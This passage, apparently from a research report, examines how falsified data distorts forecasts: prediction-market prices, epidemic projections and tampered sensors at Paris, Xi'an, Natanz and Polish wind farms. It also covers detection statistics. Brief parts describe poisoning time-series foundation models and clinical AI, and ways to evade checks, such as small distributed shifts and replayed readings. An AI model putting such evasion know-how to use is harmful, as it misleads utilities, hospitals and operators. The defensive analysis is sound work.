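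A false final price can also mislead people who never bet. A forecasting model that samples Bitcoin's price exactly at the end of each period includes the distortion in its data. The error is small and partly reverses within seconds, so it matters most to models that forecast over very short periods.

### Bets as forecasts for other sectors

Prediction markets also produce forecasts that other organisations can use. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) converted the prices of temperature bets on the exchange Kalshi into forecasts for seven US cities. An hour after trading opened on the day before the forecast date, the market's typical error (root mean square) was 2.44°F, about 10% lower than the best public forecast's 2.70°F. The error of a weighted combination of six public forecasts was only about 3% larger than the market's.

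Crosier recommends using the market forecast for decisions such as planning electricity supply. In Chicago, each extra degree Fahrenheit above 75°F adds roughly 340 to 480 megawatts to peak evening demand. An error in the market forecast could therefore cause an error in a utility's load forecast without any tampering at the utility.

The bets in Crosier's data settled on the official temperature at one named station per city, such as Midway airport in Chicago. Someone who distorts that reading can win a bet, as is suspected to have happened at the Paris airport. Even the possibility of tampering can distort the forecast. If traders see a probability r that someone will raise the reading by d degrees, the market forecast rises by

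r × d

A 10% chance of a false 5°F rise makes the forecast 0.5°F too high for the city's real temperature. On a hot day in Chicago, that error would add 170 to 240 megawatts to a load forecast that used the temperature forecast.

This bias would barely show in the market's accuracy record. If traders always allowed for tampering but nobody tampered, a constant bias of 0.5°F would raise the typical error only from 2.44 to about 2.49°F, still below that of the best public forecast. This is an illustrative calculation, not one of Crosier's results. Kalshi replaced the National Weather Service with The Weather Company as its source for settling these bets after 12 August 2026, but even a better data supplier doesn't remove the risk if the original thermometer is wrong.

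Election markets can pass on errors in a similar way. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that market forecasts of the national presidential race were more accurate than every poll-based model. Markets on individual House seats were less accurate because there was little trading, so traders could gain little money by correcting a price.

A fake poll in August 2026 drew attention to the possibility of rigging prediction markets with false data. In *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, Allyn (2026) writes that the stunt may not have been an attempt to rig the markets, but reports growing concern about such attempts before November's midterm elections.

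A fake poll may be harder to disprove than a false report of an attack on the White House, because no one knows the true level of support until the election. It would probably have the most effect on the market for a local race with little trading. If a poll-based model also used the fake poll, its forecast could move in the same direction as the market's, and comparing the two would not reveal the error.

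### How far quick correction helps

Markets often correct errors quickly because traders who know a price is wrong can profit from it. Dai and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which prices stayed accurate because other traders expected manipulation and allowed for it. They also cite earlier attempts to manipulate real prediction markets, where the effects on prices soon disappeared. The ten-minute recovery after the AP tweet fits this pattern.

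A price recovery does not undo trades already made at the wrong price. During the US flash crash of May 2010, which false data did not cause, most prices recovered within half an hour. By then, some trades had taken place at prices 60% or more away from those just before the crash, according to an LSE blog post. Exchanges can cancel extreme trades, but investors can still lose money on less extreme ones. Risk Management Magazine's *Too Fast for the Market* (2013) reports that one investor lost $17,000 by selling Procter & Gamble shares as they fell by more than 30%. A five-minute bet has the same problem, because it pays out on the closing price even if that price reverses ten seconds later.

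Arbitrage, buying where a price is low and selling where it is high, can also spread a false price. It keeps Bitcoin prices on different exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of each other. When a trader pushed up the price on Binance, arbitrage could carry the rise to other exchanges and through them into Chainlink's combined price.

Using several data vendors protects against an altered feed if the vendors do not share a source. In 2013, a program could have compared the false AP tweet with AP's news wire and waited for confirmation. Waiting also delays the response to true stories, which may appear in only one place at first. Several posts that appear to agree may come from one person. In Wang and Saxena's tests, false items that claimed agreement among several sources changed 62% of decisions, the same as the average for all false news.

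Trading halts stop large, sudden moves, but a trader can win a five-minute Bitcoin bet by moving the price a few hundredths of a percent, too little to trigger a halt. In the temperature market, the bias from expected tampering could persist because neither halts nor arbitrage would remove it. Traders are paid according to the station's reading, so a price that allows for tampering is correct for the bet but gives a grid operator a biased temperature forecast.

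## Models and natural experiments in public-health data

There appears to be no published experiment that attacks a forecasting model built for epidemics. Public-health forecasts might seem an easy target, because nobody can profit from correcting a false count of flu cases as a trader can from correcting a false price, and the true number of infections usually stays unknown.

The closest study to an attack on public-health forecasts is Zhang and colleagues' work on time-series foundation models, whose test data included health series. Their attacker did not need to know the future, because the attack pushed the model toward a distorted copy of its own forecast. Reversing the trend in an epidemic forecast would make a rise look like a fall. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) tests such models on weekly US figures for flu-like illness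 and flu hospital admissions, but without an attacker. Research on data poisoning in health tends to concern clinical AI. For example, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical radiology program that misses early lung cancers because an insider added 250 poisoned images to a million.

The evidence on epidemic forecasts therefore comes from simple arithmetic, models of dishonest reporting, and accidents.

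### From clinic to forecast

Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting*, survey the data that forecasters use. Five common signals have different weaknesses.

| Signal | What it measures | Ordinary source of error | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reports | Positive tests | Changes in how many people get tested | Clinic, laboratory, anyone who can write to the agency's server |
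| Hospital admissions | Patients ill enough to need a bed | Admissions lag behind infections | Hospital, anyone who can write to the agency's server |
| Wastewater | Traces of the virus in sewage | Rain and sampling differences | Someone at the sampling site or laboratory |
| Online searches | People looking up symptoms | News coverage | Anyone who can automate searches |
| Self-reports | Symptoms, masks, vaccination | Poor memory, embarrassment | The people who answer |

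A forecaster cleans these data, lines up their dates and fits a model. Some models use patterns from past seasons. Others divide the population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculate how people move between them. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

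Late reports affect some places more than others. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, compare early counts of flu-like illness in several Latin American countries with the final ones, and find that some countries' figures settle much sooner than others'. Forecasters commonly correct for late reports by dividing the count so far by the share of reports that has usually arrived by then:

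estimated final count = reports so far / usual share received

If 180 reports have arrived and 80% have usually arrived by that point, the forecaster divides 180 by 0.8 and estimates 225. This correction also magnifies false reports. If half the reports have usually arrived, ten invented cases add 20 to the estimate. If an attacker holds back reports, the forecaster still divides by the usual share and gets an estimate that is too low.

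Other corrections deal with changes in testing. *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined several data sources to forecast flu and adjusted one of them for testing rates and test sensitivity. It also checked whether later data revisions changed the assessment of the forecasts. *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems* goes further by giving the forecasting model information about how each system reports and revises its data. This made forecasts more accurate and stable, including on heavily revised weekly US data that hospitals use for near-term planning. The study did not test deliberate tampering. An attacker who can submit revisions could rewrite several past weeks at once, and a model that expects revisions may accept them.

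### How one low count changes a projection

Suppose weekly cases are 100, 150 and 225. They grow by half each week, so a simple projection for four weeks later is

225 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 1,139

If someone cuts the latest count by 20%, to 180, the growth factor falls to 180/150 = 1.2, and the projection becomes

180 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 373

The projection falls by 67% because the false count enters the calculation five times, once as the starting level and four times through the growth factor. Raising the last count by 20%, to 270, has a larger effect in absolute terms and gives a projection of about 2,834.

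A longer fitting window reduces the latest count's effect on the forecast. The next table assumes that cases also grew by half in the two earlier weeks, from about 44 to 67 and then to 100. The forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of the counts, so steady growth appears as a constant slope.

| Weeks of data used | Projection from true counts | Projection after the last count is cut to 180 |
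|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,139 | 373 |
| 3 | 1,139 | 605 |
| 5 | 1,139 | 833 |

But a longer window makes the forecast slower to respond to a real change. If people had started staying at home and growth really had fallen to 20% a week, the correct forecast would be 373, and the five-week projection would be more than double that. Robust regression has the same problem, because a real turning point looks like an outlier at first.

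A second signal can limit the damage without this delay. If virus levels in wastewater are still growing by half each week, averaging the two growth factors gives 1.35 and a projection of about 598. That is still far too low, and the wastewater data is mainly useful for showing that the two signals disagree. If staff investigate and set the latest case count aside, they can project from 150 with the wastewater growth rate and get 1,139 again. Hospital admissions are less useful for this in the first week or two, because many newly infected people are not yet ill enough to be admitted.

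An attacker who falsifies every week's count by the same percentage does less harm than one who falsifies only the last. With counts of 80, 120 and 180, the growth factor is still 1.5 and the projection is 911, only 20% too low. Most of the damage comes when the percentage changes, including when the falsification stops. If the next week's true count of 338 follows an uncorrected 180, cases seem to have grown by 88% in a week, and the two-week method projects about 4,170 cases four weeks later instead of 1,709.

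### Misreporting without a hacker

*Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology* (Su, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a national study in Kenya by Jakubowski and colleagues. No attacker altered the survey, but its results differed widely from direct observation: only 12% of people said that they did not wear masks, while observation found that nearly 90% did not.

An error of this size could reverse a forecast. Suppose R would be 1.3 if nobody wore a mask and 30% lower if everyone did. If 88% wore masks, as the survey answers suggest, R would be 0.96 and the epidemic would shrink. If only 10% did, R would be 1.26 and it would grow. A model that also used case counts would soon show that something was wrong, but the forecaster might blame a new variant instead of the survey.

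Su and colleagues built a model of this kind of misreporting. Each week, a health authority asks simulated people whether they are vaccinated and wear a mask. Only people who are unvaccinated or unmasked have a reason to lie, such as keeping access to a workplace or avoiding a penalty. The researchers set the rate of deception at 5 to 15% for vaccination and 40 to 80% for masks, based on earlier studies. Some people never answer, and people who have recovered from the disease always tell the truth.

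The authority estimates what kind of person is behind each answer. If θ is a person's true behaviour and m the answer, then

P(θ | m) ∝ P(m | θ) × P(θ) × e^(−λD(θ))

The first two terms on the right are ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose 40 people in 100 wear masks and say so, and half of the other 60 falsely claim to. Then 70 claim to wear one, and each claim has a 40/70, or 57%, chance of being true. In the last term, D measures how badly a given behaviour would predict hospital admissions, and λ sets how much this counts. If admissions are too high for a population that mostly wears masks, the authority gives less weight to claims of mask-wearing, then adjusts its recommendations on vaccines and masks.

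The simulations covered 10,000 people for 26 weeks, with 100 runs of each version. The table shows when R fell below 1. "Low" means initial rates of 5% for vaccination and 10% for masking, and "high" means 15% for both.

| Who lies | Low initial rates | High initial rates |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Week 17 | Week 5 |
| Some people with a reason to | Week 24 | Week 9 |
| Everyone with a reason to | Not within 26 weeks | Week 18 |

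The row in which nobody lies shows an ideal rather than a likely outcome. The study's appendix proves that complete honesty is unstable whenever people gain anything by lying about masks.

In another test, where some people lied, the authority's adaptive policy cut peak hospitalisations by 36% compared with a policy chosen at random. This comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because a real authority that distrusted its survey could still follow hospital admissions. Comparing the method with that approach would show more clearly what the survey answers add.

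A test with real US vaccination and hospital data is more informative, although the researchers added the false reports themselves. Compared with the best alternative, their correction method cut the error in estimated vaccination by 72% when lying depended on people's risk, by 34% when the same bias persisted and by 21% when people lied in a coordinated way, which is the case closest to an organised campaign. It did no better than simpler methods when the errors were random. When the bias drifted over time, methods that used the raw reports did better, so an attacker who shifted the bias gradually could make the corrected estimates worse than uncorrected ones.

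The method also assumes that no one has falsified the hospital data. An attacker who lowered the admission counts could make false claims of mask-wearing look credible, and one who raised them could make the authority distrust true claims. Hospitals and local officials may have their own reasons to misreport, as with falsified air-quality readings.

The *COVI White Paper* (2020), a proposal for a Canadian contact-tracing app, describes a caller who pretends to have someone's test results and persuades that person to tick every symptom. The app would then raise the risk levels of that person and their contacts. The designers planned to accept a confirmed diagnosis only with a one-time code from a health authority, and to give self-reported symptoms much less weight once such codes were available. They also advised employers and others not to accept the app's risk level as proof of illness,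 because doing so would reward false reports.

### The English cases lost in a spreadsheet

In autumn 2020, thousands of COVID-19 cases in England did not reach the public figures or the national contact-tracing service for up to eight days. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) lists 15,841 delayed cases from 25 September to 2 October, most of them from the last few days. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, explain that the agency passed on test results in an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows, so cases beyond that limit were left out. People who had tested positive still received their results.

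Fetzer and Graeber estimate that the missing cases made up 15 to 20% of all cases in the period. The share missing from the daily figures was probably higher, since about 1,980 cases a day were missing while the reported figures averaged 4,853 in the week before the discovery. After staff added the lost cases, the daily figure rose to 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 on 4 October, so part of the apparent surge in new infections came from the correction.

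Some places lost many more cases than others, apparently by chance. Fetzer and Graeber compared 315 local districts before and after the error and found that infections and deaths rose more where more cases had reached contact tracers late. They estimated that the delay led to 126,836 to 185,188 extra infections and 1,521 to 2,049 extra deaths. The result held when they controlled for more than 50 district characteristics, but they advised against taking these estimates at face value, because infections spread between districts and grow nonlinearly. They later published a version of the study in a leading journal as *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021). Johns Hopkins University's appraisal, *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, called the evidence strong but warned that some unmeasured cause of growth in infections might have been more common in the districts with more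 delays.

Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, followed individuals instead of districts. They compared 15,285 people whose records were delayed with 43,742 others who tested positive at community sites at about the same time. Most of these people's contacts had met them before the test result, so a faster call could not have prevented those contacts from being infected, but it could have stopped them from infecting others. The table therefore shows what happened among the contacts of infected contacts.

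| Outcome | Delayed group | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, all contacts | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Infected, contacts outside the household | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Admitted to hospital | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Died within 28 days | 0 of 6,045 | 3 of 21,201 |

The delay probably caused some infections outside the home, but most reported contacts lived in the same household, where isolation is difficult anyway. Tracing was also slow for everyone, typically taking six days from the test in the delayed group and three in the other.

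The two studies are hard to reconcile. Fetzer and Graeber's lower estimate implies about eight extra infections per delayed case. In the data of Findlater and colleagues, the higher infection rates outside the home amount to fewer than 100 extra infections at the first two steps. Each of these could have led to more, and some people caught the virus from unreported contacts. Even so, it is hard to see how 100 infections could have grown to more than 125,000 within a few weeks. Cases were already rising quickly in some regions, and Fetzer and Graeber, who compared districts, may have mistaken this rise for an effect of the error. Findlater and colleagues may have missed a small effect on deaths because so few people died. The rapid review *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* found only one natural experiment on contact tracing, which did not suggest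 an effect, and 12 modelling studies that reported modest benefits. It judged the evidence inconclusive.

Both studies measure the harm from late phone calls, not from a wrong forecast. In *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, a statement to Parliament, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, said that the chief medical officer's view of the epidemic had not substantially changed and that the missing data had not affected the basis for local decisions. This is plausible, because analysts expect recent counts to be incomplete, but a government under criticism would also have a motive to say it.

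### What the accident shows about an attack

The English error shows that a national health agency can lose a large share of its newest cases for a week without noticing, even when no one falsifies a record or breaks a digital signature. A simple comparison of the number of records sent and received would have exposed the loss on the first day.

The accident also differed from an attack in ways that probably limited the harm. It affected districts more or less at random, which made it useful to researchers. An attacker could concentrate on one city at the start of an outbreak, or remove cases gradually to avoid a sudden gap. The laboratories' original records survived, so staff could restore every case within hours of finding the error. An attacker with access to those records might also alter or delete them.

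On the other hand, the accident affected contact tracing as well as the public figures, because the same file supplied both. A man-in-the-middle attacker who altered only the copy sent to forecasters would leave contact tracing untouched, so the estimate of 1,500 deaths does not measure the damage from that attack.

### Beds, staff, vaccines and warnings

In the growth example, suppose that 5% of new cases need a hospital bed for a week. The hospital would need 57 beds under the true projection and 19 under the false one. If its warning threshold is 500 weekly cases, projected cases reach it in two weeks with the true data and in six with the false data.

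The hospital would lose those four weeks of warning only if the attacker kept the false trend going. Forecasters usually update every week, so the attacker would have to hide a growing share of the cases.

| Weeks after the first false count | True cases | Cases reported to show 20% growth | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 180 | 20% |
| 1 | 338 | 216 | 36% |
| 2 | 506 | 259 | 49% |
| 3 | 759 | 311 | 59% |
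| 4 | 1,139 | 373 | 67% |

By the third or fourth week, staff would see from the hospital's own wards that the forecast was wrong. A single false count might therefore lose the hospital a week of preparation, and a sustained attack perhaps two or three. The delay may be tolerable for beds, because a hospital can postpone planned operations at short notice. Extra nurses are harder to find in a week, especially if neighbouring hospitals need them too. A forecast that is too high also does harm, because patients lose operations that the hospital had room for.

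Vaccine planning depends less on the latest week's data. Health agencies order flu vaccine months ahead, so an attacker would need to distort data from past seasons or long-running surveys. Recent data matters more when agencies decide which district gets scarce doses first, especially where local counts are small. False claims of vaccination have a slower effect. If 80% of people say they are vaccinated but only 70% are, the agency may end its campaign too early.

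Programs that watch for outbreaks raise an alarm when visits or cases exceed the usual level. *An Epidemiological Network Model for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Reis, Kohane and Mandl, 2007) points out that sudden changes in how people use health care can mislead these programs. Worried but healthy people may crowd emergency departments, while others stay away for fear of infection. An attacker could try to cause either change with a false rumour, without touching a health record. The hospital's counts would be accurate, but the program might report a false outbreak or miss a real one.

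## Recorded cases of tampered sensors and feeds

In April 2026, a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris twice recorded a sudden evening rise in temperature, and a few people who had bet on a warmer day won thousands of dollars. France's weather service, Météo-France, suspects tampering. In older cases, Chinese officials blocked air-quality monitors, a computer worm showed operators of an Iranian nuclear plant old readings, and attackers cut Polish grid operators off from live data on wind and solar farms. These people interfered with the same kinds of instruments and links that forecasters depend on, though none of them seem to have been trying to mislead a forecast.

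### Two warm evenings in Paris

Météo-France's station at the airport measures temperature, wind and visibility for pilots and air traffic controllers. Polymarket also used the station's temperature readings to settle daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris.

*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, describes a temperature spike on 6 April. The reading had averaged about 18°C all afternoon, then jumped to 22°C at about 7 p.m. and fell back. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the spike the same evening.

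The jump on 15 April was larger. The temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to station data reported in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time. On both days, the spike became the day's highest temperature.

People had bet about $1.4 million in total on the two days, and each day's volume was more than double the usual amount for Paris that month. The table combines figures from DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* and NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

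| Date | Bet on the day's highest temperature | Stake | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | It would be 21°C | $735 | nearly $14,000 |
| 6 April | It would not be 18°C | not reported | $2,200 |
| 15 April | It would not be 18°C | $119 | $21,398 |
| 15 April | It would be 22°C | $500 | over $2,500 |

Kennedy and colleagues put the largest win at $14,000 on 6 April and $20,000 on 15 April. They describe both as bets on 22°C, so the reports differ on the winning temperature on 6 April and on what the biggest winner on 15 April had bet on.

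The $119 bet paid out about $21,500. Each contract that paid $1 had therefore cost about half a cent, so other traders must have been more than 99% sure that the day's maximum would stay at 18°C. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, according to an analysis by the French firm Bubblemaps that NPR cites. The trader later deleted the account.

The temperature data are stronger evidence of tampering than the winnings, because long shots sometimes win by chance. If an exchange offered 50 bets a day at these odds, one would pay out about every four days.

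### The evidence for tampering

Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area recorded the 15 April spike. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who certifies weather data for insurance policies, told DL News that the readings showed "a sharp, isolated jump at a single station" and that this does not happen naturally.

The drop in humidity is consistent with a heater, but also with warm, dry air. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9°C without adding moisture cuts its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%. Heat bursts, which occur occasionally when air sinking from a dying thunderstorm warms and dries, produce a similar pattern. But they usually bring strong gusts, and two at one station within nine days, each on an evening of heavy betting, would be a remarkable coincidence.

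Météo-France's technicians examined the sensor data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data processing system. The complaint was based partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but the agency has not said publicly what those findings were.

No official has confirmed a method, though weather enthusiasts and bettors suggested a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter, and Hallali considers a portable heat source plausible. Météo-France said at the end of August that the investigation was continuing, according to Claims Journal (2026). Apparently no one had been arrested by then.

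The people who noticed the spikes all had a reason to watch that station. Infoclimat's members follow the weather as a hobby, bettors had money at stake, and Hallali's firm had insurance clients at the airport. But their first warning did not prevent the second spike nine days later, so finding a false reading within hours is of limited use if nobody has the authority to act on it.

### What the betting platforms changed

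On 19 April, Polymarket began settling its Paris bets with readings from another airport, Paris-Le Bourget. This stopped anyone from profiting in the same way at Charles de Gaulle, but the bets still depended on a single station. Polymarket did not answer reporters' questions about the case.

Its competitor Kalshi gained an extra check when it switched to The Weather Company's data. According to Claims Journal, The Weather Company compares each reading with nearby stations and a weather model's analysis, and removes physically implausible values. Its data include readings from more than 400,000 personal weather stations.

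This check would probably have caught a 5°C jump at one station. It might miss a half-degree rise, which is enough to win a bet when the true maximum is just below the next threshold. Bettors have more reason to tamper now that Kalshi's weather and climate trading has grown by 500% in a year and is on track for $1.1 billion a year.

The Paris case suggests that someone could profit from a weather market by heating the thermometer instead of predicting the weather. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) describes weather markets as far less vulnerable to insider trading than other prediction markets. That is true if insiders can only learn about the outcome and not change it, since nobody knows tomorrow's temperature in advance.

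In July, France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website. Its *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) gives the promotion of illegal gambling as the reason. The ANJ had been looking into Polymarket since November 2024, long before the temperature spikes, so the order is not evidence about them.

### Did the false readings change a forecast?

Nobody has shown that the Paris readings affected a weather forecast. Data assimilation limits the effect of false readings from one station, and even the attack on GenCast required altering millions of grid values.

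A load forecast that used the airport's temperature directly would have been more exposed. In an equally weighted average of 30 stations, a 5°C error at one station moves the result by 0.17°C. Even a forecast based on that station alone might have changed little, because both spikes happened at mild temperatures, when people need little heating or cooling. The same false rise on a freezing evening could have caused the forecast to miss much of the demand for heating.

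Hallali warned that errors in airport readings can be dangerous because pilots use them for takeoff and landing. Warm air is thinner, so a temperature reading that is too high leads a crew to plan for a longer takeoff than it needs. A reading that is too low would be more dangerous. Whoever caused the Paris spikes only needed a higher reading, but a bet on a cold day would reward someone for lowering it.

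### Blocked air samplers in Xi'an

In February and March 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an blocked the air intake of a pollution monitor with cotton to make it record cleaner air. When the monitoring station moved to a new site, a local environmental official had kept a key and memorised the password to its computer. He and his colleagues entered the station repeatedly, and afterwards two of them deleted the security video. China's Supreme People's Court later published the case as a guide for other courts.

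The station sent its readings every hour to the national monitoring centre, which published them online. The environment ministry also used them to rank 74 cities by air quality. On 5 March, the centre's staff noticed during a routine review that the station's figures were clearly too low, and an inspection exposed the fraud. In 2017, a court sentenced the officials to prison.

The officials were charged with damaging a computer information system, although they had used cotton rather than software. In its complaint, Météo-France similarly treats an instrument as part of a data processing system. On both views, tampering with the air around a sensor is a way of tampering with the computer system it feeds. A digital signature on the readings does not prevent this.

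This kind of tampering could affect a forecast more than the Paris spikes could, because it continued for weeks. An air-quality forecast based on recent readings would start too low each day, and a model later trained on those readings would underestimate the district's pollution. The officials also had an advantage over an outside attacker because their own local office was responsible for protecting air quality.

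### Stuxnet's recorded readings

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. Many experts and news reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the German security specialist Ralph Langner, describes how one version hid the damage. The worm took over the controllers that protected the centrifuges from excessive pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the valves and the pressure rose. The operators' screens and automatic alarms received the old readings and showed nothing wrong.

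This was a man-in-the-middle attack inside the controller, between the sensors and everyone who relied on them. Replayed true readings are consistent with one another, so they would pass a residual check, and they include the random errors of real instruments, which some invented readings lack. The attacker can also produce them without knowing the plant's equations.

Checking for exact repetition makes a replay easier to detect, because real measurements almost never repeat a whole sequence to the last digit. A replay also becomes less plausible as conditions change. Readings from a constant industrial process might look much the same all day, but a grid operator who saw the 3 a.m. load at breakfast time would soon be suspicious. To mislead a load forecast, an attacker would need to replay readings from a similar day, and even those would stop matching the weather or the neighbouring grids.

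A Belarusian antivirus company found the Stuxnet worm in 2010 while examining a customer's computers in Iran that kept restarting. Instruments at the plant had not exposed it. The worm had spread beyond its target, and researchers needed months to work out what it did. Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, considered Stuxnet a plausible cause, though the version responsible may have been a later one that changed the centrifuges' speed.

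Stuxnet is strong evidence that false readings can deceive operators outside a laboratory, but weaker evidence about forecasting, because the replayed readings hid the plant's current state. Its makers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant and a way to carry the worm into a network not connected to the internet.

### Missing data from Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control and communication equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms. An investigation published a month later by CERT Polska, the national response team, found that the attackers had entered through poorly protected remote-access equipment. They damaged the software of the devices that relay readings and commands at the substations connecting the farms to the grid. The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept producing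 electricity. A separate attack on a large heating plant the same day failed to interrupt the heat supply.

CERT Polska linked the attack to a group that Western governments associate with Russia's security service. The security company ESET attributed it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence unit. The attack came during cold weather and snowstorms, when a power cut would have done more harm than usual.

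The attackers removed data instead of falsifying it. Missing data is usually less dangerous to a forecaster than false data, because a blank feed is obvious. The operator can estimate a wind farm's output from the weather and from flows elsewhere on the grid until the connection returns. The estimate would be less accurate than a live reading, and losing data from many farms at once could force the operator to keep more power in reserve.

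A device that relays a farm's output data can also change it. The attackers might have been able to send false readings, though this would have taken more knowledge of each device and had a less immediate effect. Their choice to destroy the equipment instead suggests that subtle tampering takes more than access to a feed. An attacker must also want to mislead someone and have a use for the error.

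| Case | Place of tampering | Access needed | Apparent motive | How it was found | Effect on a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 2026 (suspected) | Thermometer at an airport | Probably physical access to the sensor | Winning bets | Enthusiasts, bettors and an insurance meteorologist noticed spikes | None shown |
| Xi'an, 2016 | Air intake of a pollution monitor | Key to the station | Better pollution figures | Routine review by the national centre | Could lower air-quality forecasts; the false data entered a national ranking |
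| Natanz, before 2010 | Controllers between sensors and operators | A worm carried into an isolated network | Sabotage | A security company examined faulty computers | None intended; operators saw a false present |
| Poland, 2025 | Relay devices at wind and solar farms | Break-in through remote-access equipment | Destruction | Equipment failed and data stopped | Live data went missing; production continued |

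### Why the record may mislead

The recorded cases are probably cruder than the ones that nobody has noticed. Suppose 10 of 100 tampering cases are crude and 90 are subtle, and investigators find 90% of the crude cases but only 5% of the subtle ones. They would record nine crude cases and four or five subtle ones, so about two-thirds of the known cases would be crude, although only a tenth of all cases were.

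The Paris temperature spike on 15 April stood out because the air had already cooled to 16.9°C. If someone had warmed the sensor by one degree in the late afternoon, when it read 18.8°C, that would also have raised the day's maximum. The rise might have looked like the effect of a break in the clouds, and a bet against 18°C could still have won.

Some victims never learn that their data was tampered with. If a false temperature makes a load forecast 2% too high, the utility may blame the weather forecast or its own model. Others know but have reasons to stay silent. A trading firm may not want clients to learn that it relied on a false price, and a utility may fear penalties or further attacks. Météo-France had less reason for secrecy once enthusiasts were discussing the spikes in public.

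Even a thorough investigation may not cover forecasts. Police want to know who broke in and who profited, and engineers want to restore the equipment. To measure the effect on a forecast, someone would have to correct the false readings, rerun the model and compare the results. A lack of recorded forecasting errors is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

The record can also exaggerate the threat. A faulty sensor can produce a sudden jump that can be mistaken for tampering, and a story about a hairdryer at an airport gets more attention than one about a loose cable. The number of undetected cases is unknown, so they cannot support a claim that subtle tampering is common. At most, the four known cases show that people with a bet, a target or an enemy have interfered, or probably interfered, with readings they had access to.

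### Data corruption as a military strategy

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that using AI to analyze large amounts of data makes corrupting data a possible military strategy. The US military uses its Maven Smart System for tasks that include choosing targets in the conflict with Iran, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems that support military decisions. The paper warns that the strategy could also have profound consequences for civilian uses of data.

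When an army relies on a program to combine thousands of reports, fewer people read each one, so a false report may spread further before anyone questions it. This gives the army's enemies a motive to plant false reports. Armies and civilians both use weather and electricity data, so a state that corrupted this data for a military purpose could also mislead a utility or hospital.

Stuxnet shows that attackers were willing to falsify readings for a strategic purpose long before current AI systems existed. They did so to protect a physical attack, though, not to mislead an analyst. The Polish attackers seem to have wanted visible damage. These cases support the view that states can reach such data, but they are weaker evidence about whether states will prefer quiet corruption to destruction. Cases of quiet corruption are also harder to count, for the reasons above.

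## Tests and rules for protecting the data

Each defence has to match the place where an attacker might change the data. A lock can protect a thermometer from tampering, but the messages it sends need separate protection, such as an authentication code. Neither measure prevents someone from heating the air around the thermometer. There is good laboratory evidence for authentication, but the main binding rule for North American grid data covers only part of a reading's path to a forecast.

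### Instruments and their neighbours

Fences, locks and cameras make it harder to heat a thermometer or block an air sampler. They do little against people with a key, such as the officials in Xi'an. Guarding hundreds of small unattended stations would also be expensive, so a weather service has to rely heavily on comparing readings from different instruments.

A comparison with neighbouring stations exposes a large error at one station, like the 5°C jump in Paris. Small errors at many stations are harder to find. Suppose each station has an ordinary error of σ = 1°C, and an attacker raises every reading by d = 0.5°C. An alarm set at three times the ordinary error almost never notices. But the average of N stations has a standard error of only σ/√N, so the shift, measured in standard errors, is

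d√N / σ

The table shows how often a three-standard-error alarm would catch the attack. The last two columns apply if the stations' errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another.

| Stations | Shift, independent errors | Caught | Shift, correlated errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 22% | 1.3 | 5% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 98% | 1.5 | 7% |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit, because shared errors do not cancel out. Stations share errors when, for example, they use the same model of thermometer or strong sun warms all their housings. If the weather service wrongly assumed independent errors, its alarm for 100 stations would go off more than a third of the time even with no attack.

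A warm front also raises all 100 readings, so the service has to subtract the real temperature before averaging, using a reference that the attacker can't change. If the reference is the average of M guarded stations, the standard error of the difference between it and the average of the N exposed stations is σ√(1/N + 1/M). For 100 exposed stations and 20 guarded ones with independent errors, the shift falls from 5 standard errors to 2.0. A weather forecast could be the reference instead, but a forecast 0.5°C too cool for the whole region would look exactly like the attack.

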